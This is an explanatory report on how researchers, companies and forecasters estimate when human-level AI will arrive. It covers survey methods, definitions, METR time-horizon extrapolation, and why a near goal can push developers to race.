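# How AI Researchers and Developers Judge the Time to Human-Level AI, and Why a Near Goal Makes Them Race

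## What is being estimated, by whom, and what counts as a race

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do most mental work as well as people can. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several other companies are trying to build it, and they usually call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Governments, investors and these companies now plan around estimates of when it will arrive, and those estimates differ by decades.

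Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI could come within two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Published AI researchers gave a much later estimate when the research group AI Impacts surveyed them at the end of 2024. Their combined forecast gave a similar milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online in early October 2026, and 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

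The gap between 2028 and 2042 is partly due to the age of the answers AI Impacts collected, which were already more than eighteen months old when it published its results in September 2026. The wording of the question also accounts for some of the gap.

### One word, several milestones

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) has the strictest definitions in common use. It defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks about full automation of labour, the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

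The researchers put the 50% date for full automation at 2098, 56 years after HLMI, although an occupation is a bundle of tasks and the two milestones ought to fall close together. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that respondents may imagine people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, after machines can do every task, or may not have thought the questions through. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and people checked, treats full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a delay, but the survey question is about what machines could do, whether or not employers use them.

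Even "HLMI" has more than one meaning. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey run in 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2025) used the label for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That is a far lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than people can.

Company leaders mostly say "AGI", and they publicly disagree about what it means. Hassabis told an interviewer in January 2026 that he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities people have, including the kind of creativity that produced general relativity or a new genre of painting. He then added physical intelligence, the control of a body. Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026) reprints the exchange. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes an "Einstein Test" that Hassabis has also proposed, in which a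 system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 would have to derive general relativity by itself. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which leaves open what "most" covers. According to Hassabis's interviewer, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman considers the term AGI underdefined and would like everyone to agree that the field has already passed AGI. Hassabis replied that AGI should not become a marketing term.

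A narrower milestone avoids some of this. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an automated coder will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group distinguishes this from AGI, which it defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

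Suppose a company owns a model that reliably turns a written request into finished, tested software, including on projects that last months, for less than a programmer's salary. The model has no body, has never proposed a scientific theory, and is mediocre at sales, law and teaching.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Does the coding model qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would sooner lose its programmers than stop using AI for coding | Yes |
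| AGI, OpenAI's charter | Systems outperform people at most economically valuable work | Hardly: software is a small part of that work |
| AGI, Hassabis | Every human cognitive capability, and physical intelligence too | No: it has neither the inventiveness nor the body |
| HLMI, AI Impacts | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | No: it fails at most tasks |
| Full automation of labour, AI Impacts | Machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people | No: it could take over one occupation |

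Someone could therefore expect the automated coder in 2028 and HLMI in 2042 without contradiction. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had moved his 50% date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That date may have moved again. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update from the same group whose title puts the "intelligence explosion", a runaway speed-up of AI progress, in 2027.

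The details of a definition can matter as much as its headline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI only in terms of occupations that are mainly non-physical. The system must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each of them, and it may cost up to five times as much as human labour. A system that did this at three times the cost of human labour would count as AGI but not as HLMI. The main AGI question on the public forecasting site Metaculus includes robotic skills, which lag behind the rest, but not long stretches of independent work or new scientific insight. 80,000 Hours points out that a model could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

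A forecast date can refer to a machine in a laboratory or to a change in the economy. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the first existence of a capability, its deployment in widely used products, and the onset of measurable effects on society. Productivity in American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster than motors, so that lag is a weak guide to AI. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

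Differences in definition do not explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

### A timeline is a distribution, not a date

A careful forecaster spreads her probability over many years instead of naming one, and reserves some for the possibility that the milestone never arrives. If *T* is the year of arrival, her timeline is the curve *F(t)* = P(*T* ≤ *t*), the probability that the milestone has arrived by the end of year *t*. Her 10% year is the first year in which the curve reaches 0.10, and her 50% and 90% years are defined the same way. If she thinks there is a 15% chance that the milestone never arrives, the curve never rises above 0.85, so she has no 90% year.

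Survey researchers build such curves from a few points. Each respondent to the AI Impacts surveys gives three answers, each pairing a year with a probability. An analyst then fits a continuous distribution to each person's answers and combines the distributions into one, as Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024).

The years assigned to different probabilities can lie far apart. In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Summarizing this as "human-level AI in 2047" leaves out the one-in-ten chance that researchers saw of it arriving within about four years. Müller and Bostrom's respondents placed the 50% year between 2040 and 2050 and the 90% year in 2075. Which year matters depends on the decision. A regulator who needs five years to write rules should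 consider the 10% year carefully, while a pension fund may care more about the 90% year.

"AGI in 2042" misstates a 50% year of 2042. The phrase substitutes a different milestone and presents a 50% chance as a prediction. The researchers thought the milestone was as likely to arrive after 2042, or never, as to arrive by then, so arrival in 2033 or 2055 would not prove them wrong.

The 50% year is also not necessarily the most likely single year. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The second quarter of his probability covers seven years and the third covers eleven, so the distribution has a long right tail, and the most likely year in such a distribution tends to come before the 50% year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that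 Kokotajlo's 50% year for the intelligence explosion slipped to 2028 while the team was writing the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, but 2027 was still his most likely year, and the scenario kept it. Comparing the 2027 in the title with a later 50% year therefore overstates how much the forecast changed.

Readers can also easily overlook the conditions attached to a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then for the year in which this would happen if it did. The median expert answered 80% and 2050. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% conditional chance of agreement by 2050 gives an unconditional chance of roughly 40% by that year. The experts' conditional 75% year is 2065, so the unconditional chance probably reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because each figure is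 a median over different people's answers. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown, so a political decision to slow down could delay the automated coder without proving the forecast wrong.

### Whose judgement it is

Four groups of people supply most of the dates, and each of them has a different view of the problem.

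Researchers who publish at AI conferences are the largest group. AI Impacts invited people who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one journal to the 2024 round of its survey, and analysed 1,580 responses. These researchers know the technology, and most of them have no stake in one company's success. But building a good algorithm is a different skill from predicting where a field will be in fifteen years. The survey's organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

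Company staff have information that outsiders lack, especially about unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary from November 2026, Zvi notes that one estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier pace when it included recent internal models. Staff opinion is harder to measure. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at companies and universities in August and September 2025, and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Twenty-five interviews can reveal such a divide but are too few to measure its size across thousands of employees.

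Company leaders have the same inside view, but they also have a reason to sound optimistic, because they raise money on the promise of future progress. 80,000 Hours counts them among the people who have been most right about recent progress, though it judges them too optimistic overall. Leaders may also use their forecasts to influence people. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

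The last group is experienced forecasters. It includes superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record on questions about politics and economics), Metaculus users, and specialists such as the AI Futures Project. They have a real track record, but mostly on events a year or two away, and nobody has one on human-level AI. Many of the most enthusiastic also chose to forecast AI because they already thought it important.

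Different groups can give closer estimates when they answer the same question. Using the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, superforecasters gave a median of 2047 and AI experts gave a median of 2050. Estimates from surveys with different wording differ by half a century.

### Races, distance and gaps

A race is a contest in which most of the prize goes to whoever finishes first, so a runner-up who arrives a month later with an equally good product gets little. Most commercial rivalry is milder. The second-largest carmaker can make a good profit, and a late entrant with a better car can still win customers.

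Whether human-level AI is a winner-takes-all prize is an open question. It would be if the first company to automate AI research could then improve its systems faster than anyone else, so that a lead of a few months kept growing. If rivals could copy each advance within months, they would share the prize. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed agreed that AI could eventually improve itself, but they disagreed about when, and the academics among them doubted that growth would be explosive. Companies' behaviour depends more on what they believe about the prize than on what is true, so a company convinced that the winner takes everything will hurry even if the market has room for several.

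People who assess AI risks often use the broader term "competitive dynamics", which also covers ordinary rivalry. In a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, 272 experts assessed 24 categories of risk and placed competitive dynamics among the five most likely to cause the most severe harms, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

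Two quantities describe a competitor's position in a race. The distance to the goal is how much time or work the competitor thinks remains before human-level AI. The gap between competitors is how far one developer is ahead of another. People confuse the two when they call a race "close", which can mean either that human-level AI is near or that the developers are about even.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates both the distance to the goal, in its dates for the automated coder, and the gap between competitors. It puts the best Chinese model about four months behind the best American one on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and adds that the index arguably understates the true gap. If the goal is ten years away, a laboratory four months behind has dozens of chances to catch up, and the leader has little reason to worry about losing a few weeks. If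 the goal is six months away, the same gap may decide who reaches it first. The follower could then give up or gamble on a shortcut, and the leader could feel safe enough to spend a month on extra testing. If the two are level, neither can spend that month testing without risking falling behind. So knowing that the goal is near is not enough to predict who will hurry.

A gap of a given number of months also represents more index points when progress is faster. The index has lately risen by about 15 points a year, so a four-month gap equals about 5 points. If progress doubled in speed, the same gap would equal about 10.

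A forecast can affect a company's conduct through several steps. Someone makes an estimate, the company's leaders come to feel that the goal is near, they feel pressure to get there before a rival, and they decide something, such as bringing a release forward or cutting the time for safety tests. This sequence can stop at any step. An executive may distrust the estimate, believe it but expect the benefits to be shared, or feel the pressure but ask for a slower pace for everyone. There is some evidence that beliefs about timing affect the choices people favor, at least among those who advise on policy. Sarma and colleagues cite wargames from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had left.

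## How surveys turn researchers' opinions into a date

AI Impacts calculated its 2042 date for HLMI from many researchers' answers. The date depends on whom it asked, how it worded the questions and how it combined the answers. Changing any of these can move a date by years or even decades.

Katja Grace leads AI Impacts and ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), she describes the 2023 round. Her team wrote to about 20,000 people, every author it could find contact details for from five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The invitation gave the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, so that people with strong views about danger would have no special reason to accept or refuse. Respondents received $50 each. Before the launch, test respondents explained aloud how they understood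 the questions as they answered them.

Each respondent saw only part of the questionnaire, because the team sent most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. This let it ask more questions and try several wordings of the same one. Since wordings were assigned at random, a large difference between two groups' answers must come mainly from the wording. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

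### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts asks for dates in two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, a respondent gives the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having arrived. In the fixed-years format, she gives the chance that HLMI will have arrived within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each respondent keeps the same format throughout. AI Impacts continues to use both because it found in earlier rounds that seemingly minor changes in wording alter the answers, although someone with a settled view would produce the same curve either way.

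Suppose that Ruth, an invented respondent, took the survey in December 2024 and received the fixed-years question about HLMI. She put the chance at 20% within 10 years, 50% within 20 years and 85% within 40 years. The analysts need a probability for every year, so AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. This standard curve for waiting times starts at zero, rises, and levels off towards 100%. One number sets its shape, especially how slowly the probability builds up at the start, and another sets its scale, stretching it over a longer or shorter period. A computer searches for the pair of numbers that brings the curve closest to the answers.

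For Ruth, a shape of 2 and a scale of 12 years work well. If *t* is the number of years after the survey, her curve is

*F(t)* = 1 − (1 + *t*/12) × e^(−*t*/12)

The fitted curve gives a 20.3% chance at 10 years, 49.6% at 20 years and 84.5% at 40 years, each within half a percentage point of Ruth's answer. It crosses 50% after 20.1 years, early in 2045. It also gives a 10% chance by 2031 and a 90% chance by 2071, dates that Ruth never gave.

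The 2071 date depends on the assumption that HLMI will eventually arrive, which Ruth may not share. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it treats the 15% she left over after 40 years as the chance that HLMI arrives later. If she meant a 15% chance that HLMI never arrives, the curve misrepresents her view.

AI Impacts then combines the curves by taking the mean of all the respondents' probabilities for each year. Suppose only two other people answered, Omar and Vera, and their curves have the same shape as Ruth's. Omar thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 5 years, and Vera thinks it has an even chance of arriving within 101 years.

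| | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Within 19 years | Within 40 years | Years until 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 26% | 85% | 99% | 100% | 5 |
| Ruth | 3% | 20% | 47% | 85% | 20 |
| Vera | 0% | 1% | 4% | 14% | 101 |
| Mean of the curves | 10% | 35% | 50% | 66% | 19 |

The combined curve reaches 50% after 19 years, close to Ruth's answer. Averaging the three people's dates would have given 42 years, because Vera's 100 years would count in full. If Vera had put her 50% point at 1,000 years, the average of the dates would be more than 340 years, while the combined curve would still reach 50% after about 20. Averaging the curves limits the influence of people who think the milestone is very far off.

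People who expect HLMI very soon have a lot of influence on the early part of the curve. The combined forecast reaches 10% after 3 years, and nine tenths of that probability comes from Omar's forecast. Similarly, a minority who thought HLMI was very near could have produced the 2023 round's 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, even if most respondents saw almost no chance of it by then.

Adamczewski points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement calls. An analyst could take the median of the three people's probabilities for each year instead of the mean. This would cut the estimated chance of arrival within 3 years from 10% to 3%, but the chance within 19 years would only fall from 50% to 47%. In this example, the choice of method matters more to a reader who cares about early arrival than to one who only wants the 50% year.

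### Four rounds of answers

Portfolio lists the 50% years for HLMI in all four rounds and the 2024 figure for full automation of labour. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues), the paper on the 2023 round, gives the 2022 and 2023 figures for full automation.

| Round | Respondents | 50% year, HLMI | Years away | 50% year, full automation | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
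| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | – | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answer for full automation in 2016 was 100 years. The table omits this figure because it is a median of individual answers, not a point on a combined curve. The same respondents gave medians of 50 years for a 10% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. These numbers are round and each is double the one before, which suggests rough guesses. Sources differ by a year on the 2022 estimate. Sandkühler and colleagues describe 2047 as 13 years earlier than the previous estimate, which implies 2060.

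For the 2024 round, Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. The team then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms the final number and calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 people who answered the year before.

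The date researchers forecast for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, noted that HLMI had come eight years closer, from 45 years away to 37. Six of those years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved only two years earlier. It then moved by twelve years in the 2023 round and by five in the 2024 round.

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which is an obvious possible cause of the large shift. But AI Impacts also invited authors from all six venues in 2023, up from two conferences in 2022, so some of the twelve years could reflect new people rather than changed minds. The new people are unlikely to be the main cause, because both estimates moved earlier again in 2024, when the list of venues stayed the same, and AI Impacts got similar answers about extinction risk before and after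 the expansion.

Sarma and colleagues leave open whether the shift reflects real evidence or an old habit of placing human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away. The habit cannot explain the trend, because the predicted date has moved earlier in every round and the predicted wait has shrunk from 45 years to 18. If researchers always answered "20 years", the date would move one year later each year. The two latest answers do fall within the habitual range, though. The next round will be a better test, because a habit would keep the wait at about 20 years and the date would start moving later.

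### Why full automation comes 56 years later

In the 2024 round, the forecast date for full automation of labour was 56 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though occupations consist of tasks and full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers say it is unclear why the gap is so large, but that the definitions and the framing of the questions may explain part of it.

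AI Impacts asks some people about HLMI and others about full automation, so no respondent had to reconcile the two dates. Chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap, because those asked about full automation gave much later dates in every round.

The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation shrank from 105 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. The ratio barely changed, with full automation 3.8 times as far away as HLMI in 2022, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024. Some respondents may have been thinking of when employers would adopt such machines, but one would expect a delay between invention and use to stay at roughly the same number of years as both dates moved closer. Three rounds are too few to establish a rule, but the difference in wording seems to multiply people's estimates of the time remaining by about four rather than add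 a fixed delay.

The word "occupation" might do this by bringing difficult cases to mind. Someone who reads "every task" may think of writing, coding and driving, where AI has been improving, while someone who reads "every occupation" may picture a surgeon or a nursery teacher and base her answer on the hardest job she can think of. If this is right, people would give later dates for HLMI after naming the task they expect machines to master last. Respondents' comments could also provide evidence, since the second-round questionnaire from AI Impacts (2022) invited people to explain how they had interpreted the full-automation question and which considerations had mattered to their answers.

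Earlier questions can also influence later ones. AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines could take over particular occupations, including AI researcher. People who have just tried to imagine a machine doing their own job may be more sceptical about machines doing everyone's. AI Impacts could test whether they are by asking half the respondents about full automation before the particular occupations. If they are, that half should give earlier dates for full automation.

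Random mistakes would make some dates too early and others too late, so they don't explain why one group's dates are decades later every time. But people in a hurry may go with a first impression, which depends on the question's wording. If both questions appeared on the same screen, hurried respondents would probably notice the conflict and remove most of it, while respondents who really believe that occupations are harder to automate than tasks would leave the gap in place.

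Curve fitting may add to the gap. In the fixed-years format, the HLMI question covers the next 40 years and the full-automation question the next 50. The 2042 date is 18 years after the survey, well inside the period respondents considered. The 2098 date is 74 years after it, so the gamma curve has to extend the forecast beyond the answers of everyone who received that format.

Extending a curve this far can give strange results. Suppose one respondent gives full automation a 0% chance within 10 years, 1% within 20 and 20% within 50. Her curve rises steeply at the end and reaches 50% less than 80 years after the survey. Another respondent answers 4%, 9% and 20% for the same periods. This second respondent thinks early automation is more likely, yet her flatter curve takes about 150 years to reach 50%.

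The headline date depends on which answers it includes. Grace herself described the 2022 HLMI figure as biased because it left out the answers about full automation, which she considered a similar concept. In the 2024 round, the 50% year was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation, so people who quote only 2042 omit the later answer to nearly the same question. If AI Impacts gave both groups' curves equal weight, the 50% year would fall somewhere between those dates.

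### Who answers, and who does not

About nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. That is not unusual for a survey of this size. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. AI Impacts' own response rate in 2023 was 15%, and a comparable survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a rate of 4%.

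A survey with a normal response rate can still be heavily biased. Respondents gave HLMI an average 50% chance by 2042. The average for everyone invited would be about 95% if all those who did not reply were certain that HLMI would arrive by then, and about 5% if they were all certain that it would not. Neither extreme is plausible, but a larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow this range. Trusting the result requires evidence that the people who replied resemble those who did not.

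Some researchers refuse to take part in surveys because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected that many were written from the perspective of people who fear that AI threatens human existence.

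AI Impacts replies that such refusals are probably rare. Only about 15% of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any, and 95% of those who answer at least one reach the end. A tiny informal poll suggested that opinions might account for around 10% of refusals, though Grace thinks even this is too high. In 2024 her team let people who declined explain why through a link, but only a handful did. People who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, but only 10.3% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

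Most of this defence concerns the survey's estimates of extinction risk. For example, Grace shows that people who have thought little about the subject give the same median risk as everyone else. This is good evidence that safety advocates do not account for the risk figure, but they could still affect the dates.

One of her comparisons concerns dates. In 2023, people who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI earlier. If they had responded at the average rate, the survey would have given a slightly earlier date. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate, but they made up only around a tenth of the researchers invited and differed mainly in expecting less extreme outcomes, good or bad.

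Having too few respondents from leading AI companies probably makes the date too late as well, if these researchers expect faster progress than academics do. The effect may be modest. For example, if company researchers make up 5% of respondents but 20% of the field, and give HLMI an 80% chance of arriving by 2042, weighting them by their share of the field would raise the combined chance by 2042 from 50% to about 55%. A reader who thinks company staff know more than other researchers might give them extra weight, but that would be a judgement about expertise rather than a correction to the sample.

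Müller and Bostrom's survey shows how much the choice of group can matter. They asked four groups how likely machines were to greatly surpass humans within 30 years of HLMI: people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at conferences on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited AI authors. The median answer was 90% among the AGI conference-goers but 50% among the most-cited authors. People who attend an AGI conference have usually already decided that the subject deserves their time, so recruiting there will reach more believers than starting from a list of publications.

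The answers to AI Impacts' survey were also 21 months old when the results came out. Grace still described the results as coming soon in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*. None of the respondents had seen a model released in 2025 or 2026. In the 14 months before they answered, the 50% year had moved earlier by five years. At that pace, a survey in September 2026 would have put it in the mid-2030s, but the pace has varied so much between rounds that this is only a guess.

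### Asking the same people again

AI Impacts recruits new respondents for each round, so it cannot tell directly whether individuals have changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute instead surveys a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists every month, together with members of the public, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Sarma and colleagues note that asking the same people repeatedly shows how each person's beliefs change.

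The Delphi method also lets participants influence one another. Experts answer anonymously, see feedback on the group's answers, and revise their own, usually over several rounds. Sarma and colleagues cite a review that found 13 Delphi studies of AI's future between 2014 and 2024. A group that discussed HLMI and full automation this way would probably notice that its answers conflicted, but it might still agree on a wrong answer.

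Portfolio also reports that, in the institute's panel, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. For example, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%. The median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies do.

Nobody can score a panel's forecasts about AGI until people agree on what counts as AGI, so the institute sometimes asks panellists to predict the panel's own future judgement. In 2025 it described one such answer as a plain probability, and readers of its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, objected. The institute changed its report after criticism in which the blogger titotal seems to have played an important part. A commenter under the announcement recorded the corrected text, which says that the average expert expects 23%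 of panellists to judge in 2030 that AI most closely matches a "rapid progress" scenario.

That is a prediction about a share of people, and two experts can make it for different reasons. One may be certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, so she sees no chance that most of the panel will choose it. The other may think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that no one will. Both would answer 23%, but only the second expert thinks there is a 23% chance that the panel as a whole will consider progress rapid.

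Answers to the AGI question from April and May 2026 avoid this confusion because they give the chance that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. That event either happens or does not, so an answer of 80% is a real probability, though it is the probability of a vote. A system could meet the institute's definition for some time before most panellists agreed that it did. The conditional 50% years, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, are therefore dates for recognising AGI, and AGI itself may arrive earlier.

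These dates are also surprising compared with AI Impacts' date of 2042. AGI as the institute defines it is an easier milestone than HLMI, so it should come first. Yet the institute's experts put it eight years later, even though they answered more than a year after AI Impacts' respondents and had seen more progress.

A delay in recognition, the choice of people and the detailed definition could each explain some of this difference. A panellist who reads about cost limits and percentiles has to imagine a system passing a long series of tests, whereas a respondent who reads one sentence about "every task" can answer from a general sense of how fast AI is improving. The 2050 figure is not evidence that researchers became more cautious between 2024 and 2026.

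### Asking what is still missing

Surveys can also ask what AI still needs to reach human level. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 103 researchers answered both kinds of question. Playtech reports that 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% said they might be.

Although more than half of these 103 researchers thought a breakthrough was necessary, 66% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. That total includes 22.3% who thought it already existed, 24.3% who expected it within two years and 19.4% who expected it in three to five years. At least 19 researchers must have held both views.

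A respondent who thinks AGI is still to come can give both answers consistently if she expects the breakthrough soon. The answers are harder to reconcile if she says that AGI already exists, unless the breakthrough has already happened or she had a more demanding kind of AGI in mind when she answered the second question. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. This definition is much easier to meet than the one for HLMI. The sample of 103 also leaves a margin of error of about ten percentage points, even if the respondents were typical of the field. The poll is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, but it shows that someone can think current methods are not enough without thinking AGI is decades away.

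## How forecasters and companies extrapolate from measured progress

Some forecasters measure how quickly AI models' abilities are growing and extend the trend to a milestone, rather than relying on surveys of what researchers believe. Many use the time horizon, a measure introduced in 2025 by METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the same task.

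### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR first timed people with relevant expertise on HCAST (a collection of software tasks), RE-Bench (research problems in machine learning) and 66 new, shorter tasks. The tasks take a person from about a second to about 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

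Each AI model then attempts every task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve is logistic, an S-shape that falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* sets how steeply the curve falls, the chance of success is

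*p(t)* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Suppose a model has an *h* of four hours and a *k* of 1. The formula gives it an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, 50% for a four-hour task and 20% for a 16-hour task. Its 50% time horizon is therefore four hours, and its 80% time horizon is one hour. METR publishes both numbers for real models on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that the 80% figure is more useful to someone deciding how much work an agent can do without review.

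The four hours in a four-hour time horizon refer to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works. The model may finish such a task in minutes, and it may also fail at some tasks that take a person ten minutes.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
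| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's January 2026 table. In March, METR issued a correction that lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubles about every seven months. In January 2026 it recalculated the doubling time with a larger set of tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026). The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, from 195.8 to 196.5 days. But the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, so the estimate of recent progress depends partly on which tasks are in the test. METR's figure for the period since 2024 was 89 days. Dror Poleg, who charts a later METR results file, gives 188 days for the whole period and 129 since 2023.

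A shorter period shows a recent acceleration more clearly, but it includes fewer models, so one unusual result can change the estimate more. An acceleration can also be temporary. The blog post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of their computing budgets, it can no longer grow much faster than those budgets.

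### Extending the trend to a month of work

A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month. Increasing the time horizon from 16 hours to 167 hours multiplies it by 10.4, which takes log₂(10.4) ≈ 3.4 doublings. The forecast date is the starting date plus 3.4 times the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Wait | Date, counting from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | 10 months | early 2027 |
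| 4 months | The pace cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* | 13 to 14 months | mid-2027 |
| 131 days | METR, since 2023 | 14 to 15 months | mid-2027 |
| 197 days | METR, since 2019 | 22 months | early 2028 |

The starting point is less certain than the table suggests. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. With a doubling time of 89 days, reaching a month of work takes about 5 months from 55 hours and almost 13 months from 8.5 hours. With a doubling time of 197 days, it takes 10 to 28 months.

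The interval is wide because METR has too few difficult tasks. METR acknowledged in January that the newest models could already complete most of the tasks in the larger set, and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The long end of the curve therefore depends on a handful of results. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on a discussion forum, argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves just one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the trend. It also notes that METR mostly adds models it expects to set a record.

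A manager might also want better than even odds that a model will succeed before giving it a month's work. If real models had the same *k* as the invented one, the 80% time horizon would be a quarter of the 50% time horizon, so it would take two more doublings to reach a month. That would add 6 months at the fastest pace in the table and 13 at the slowest.

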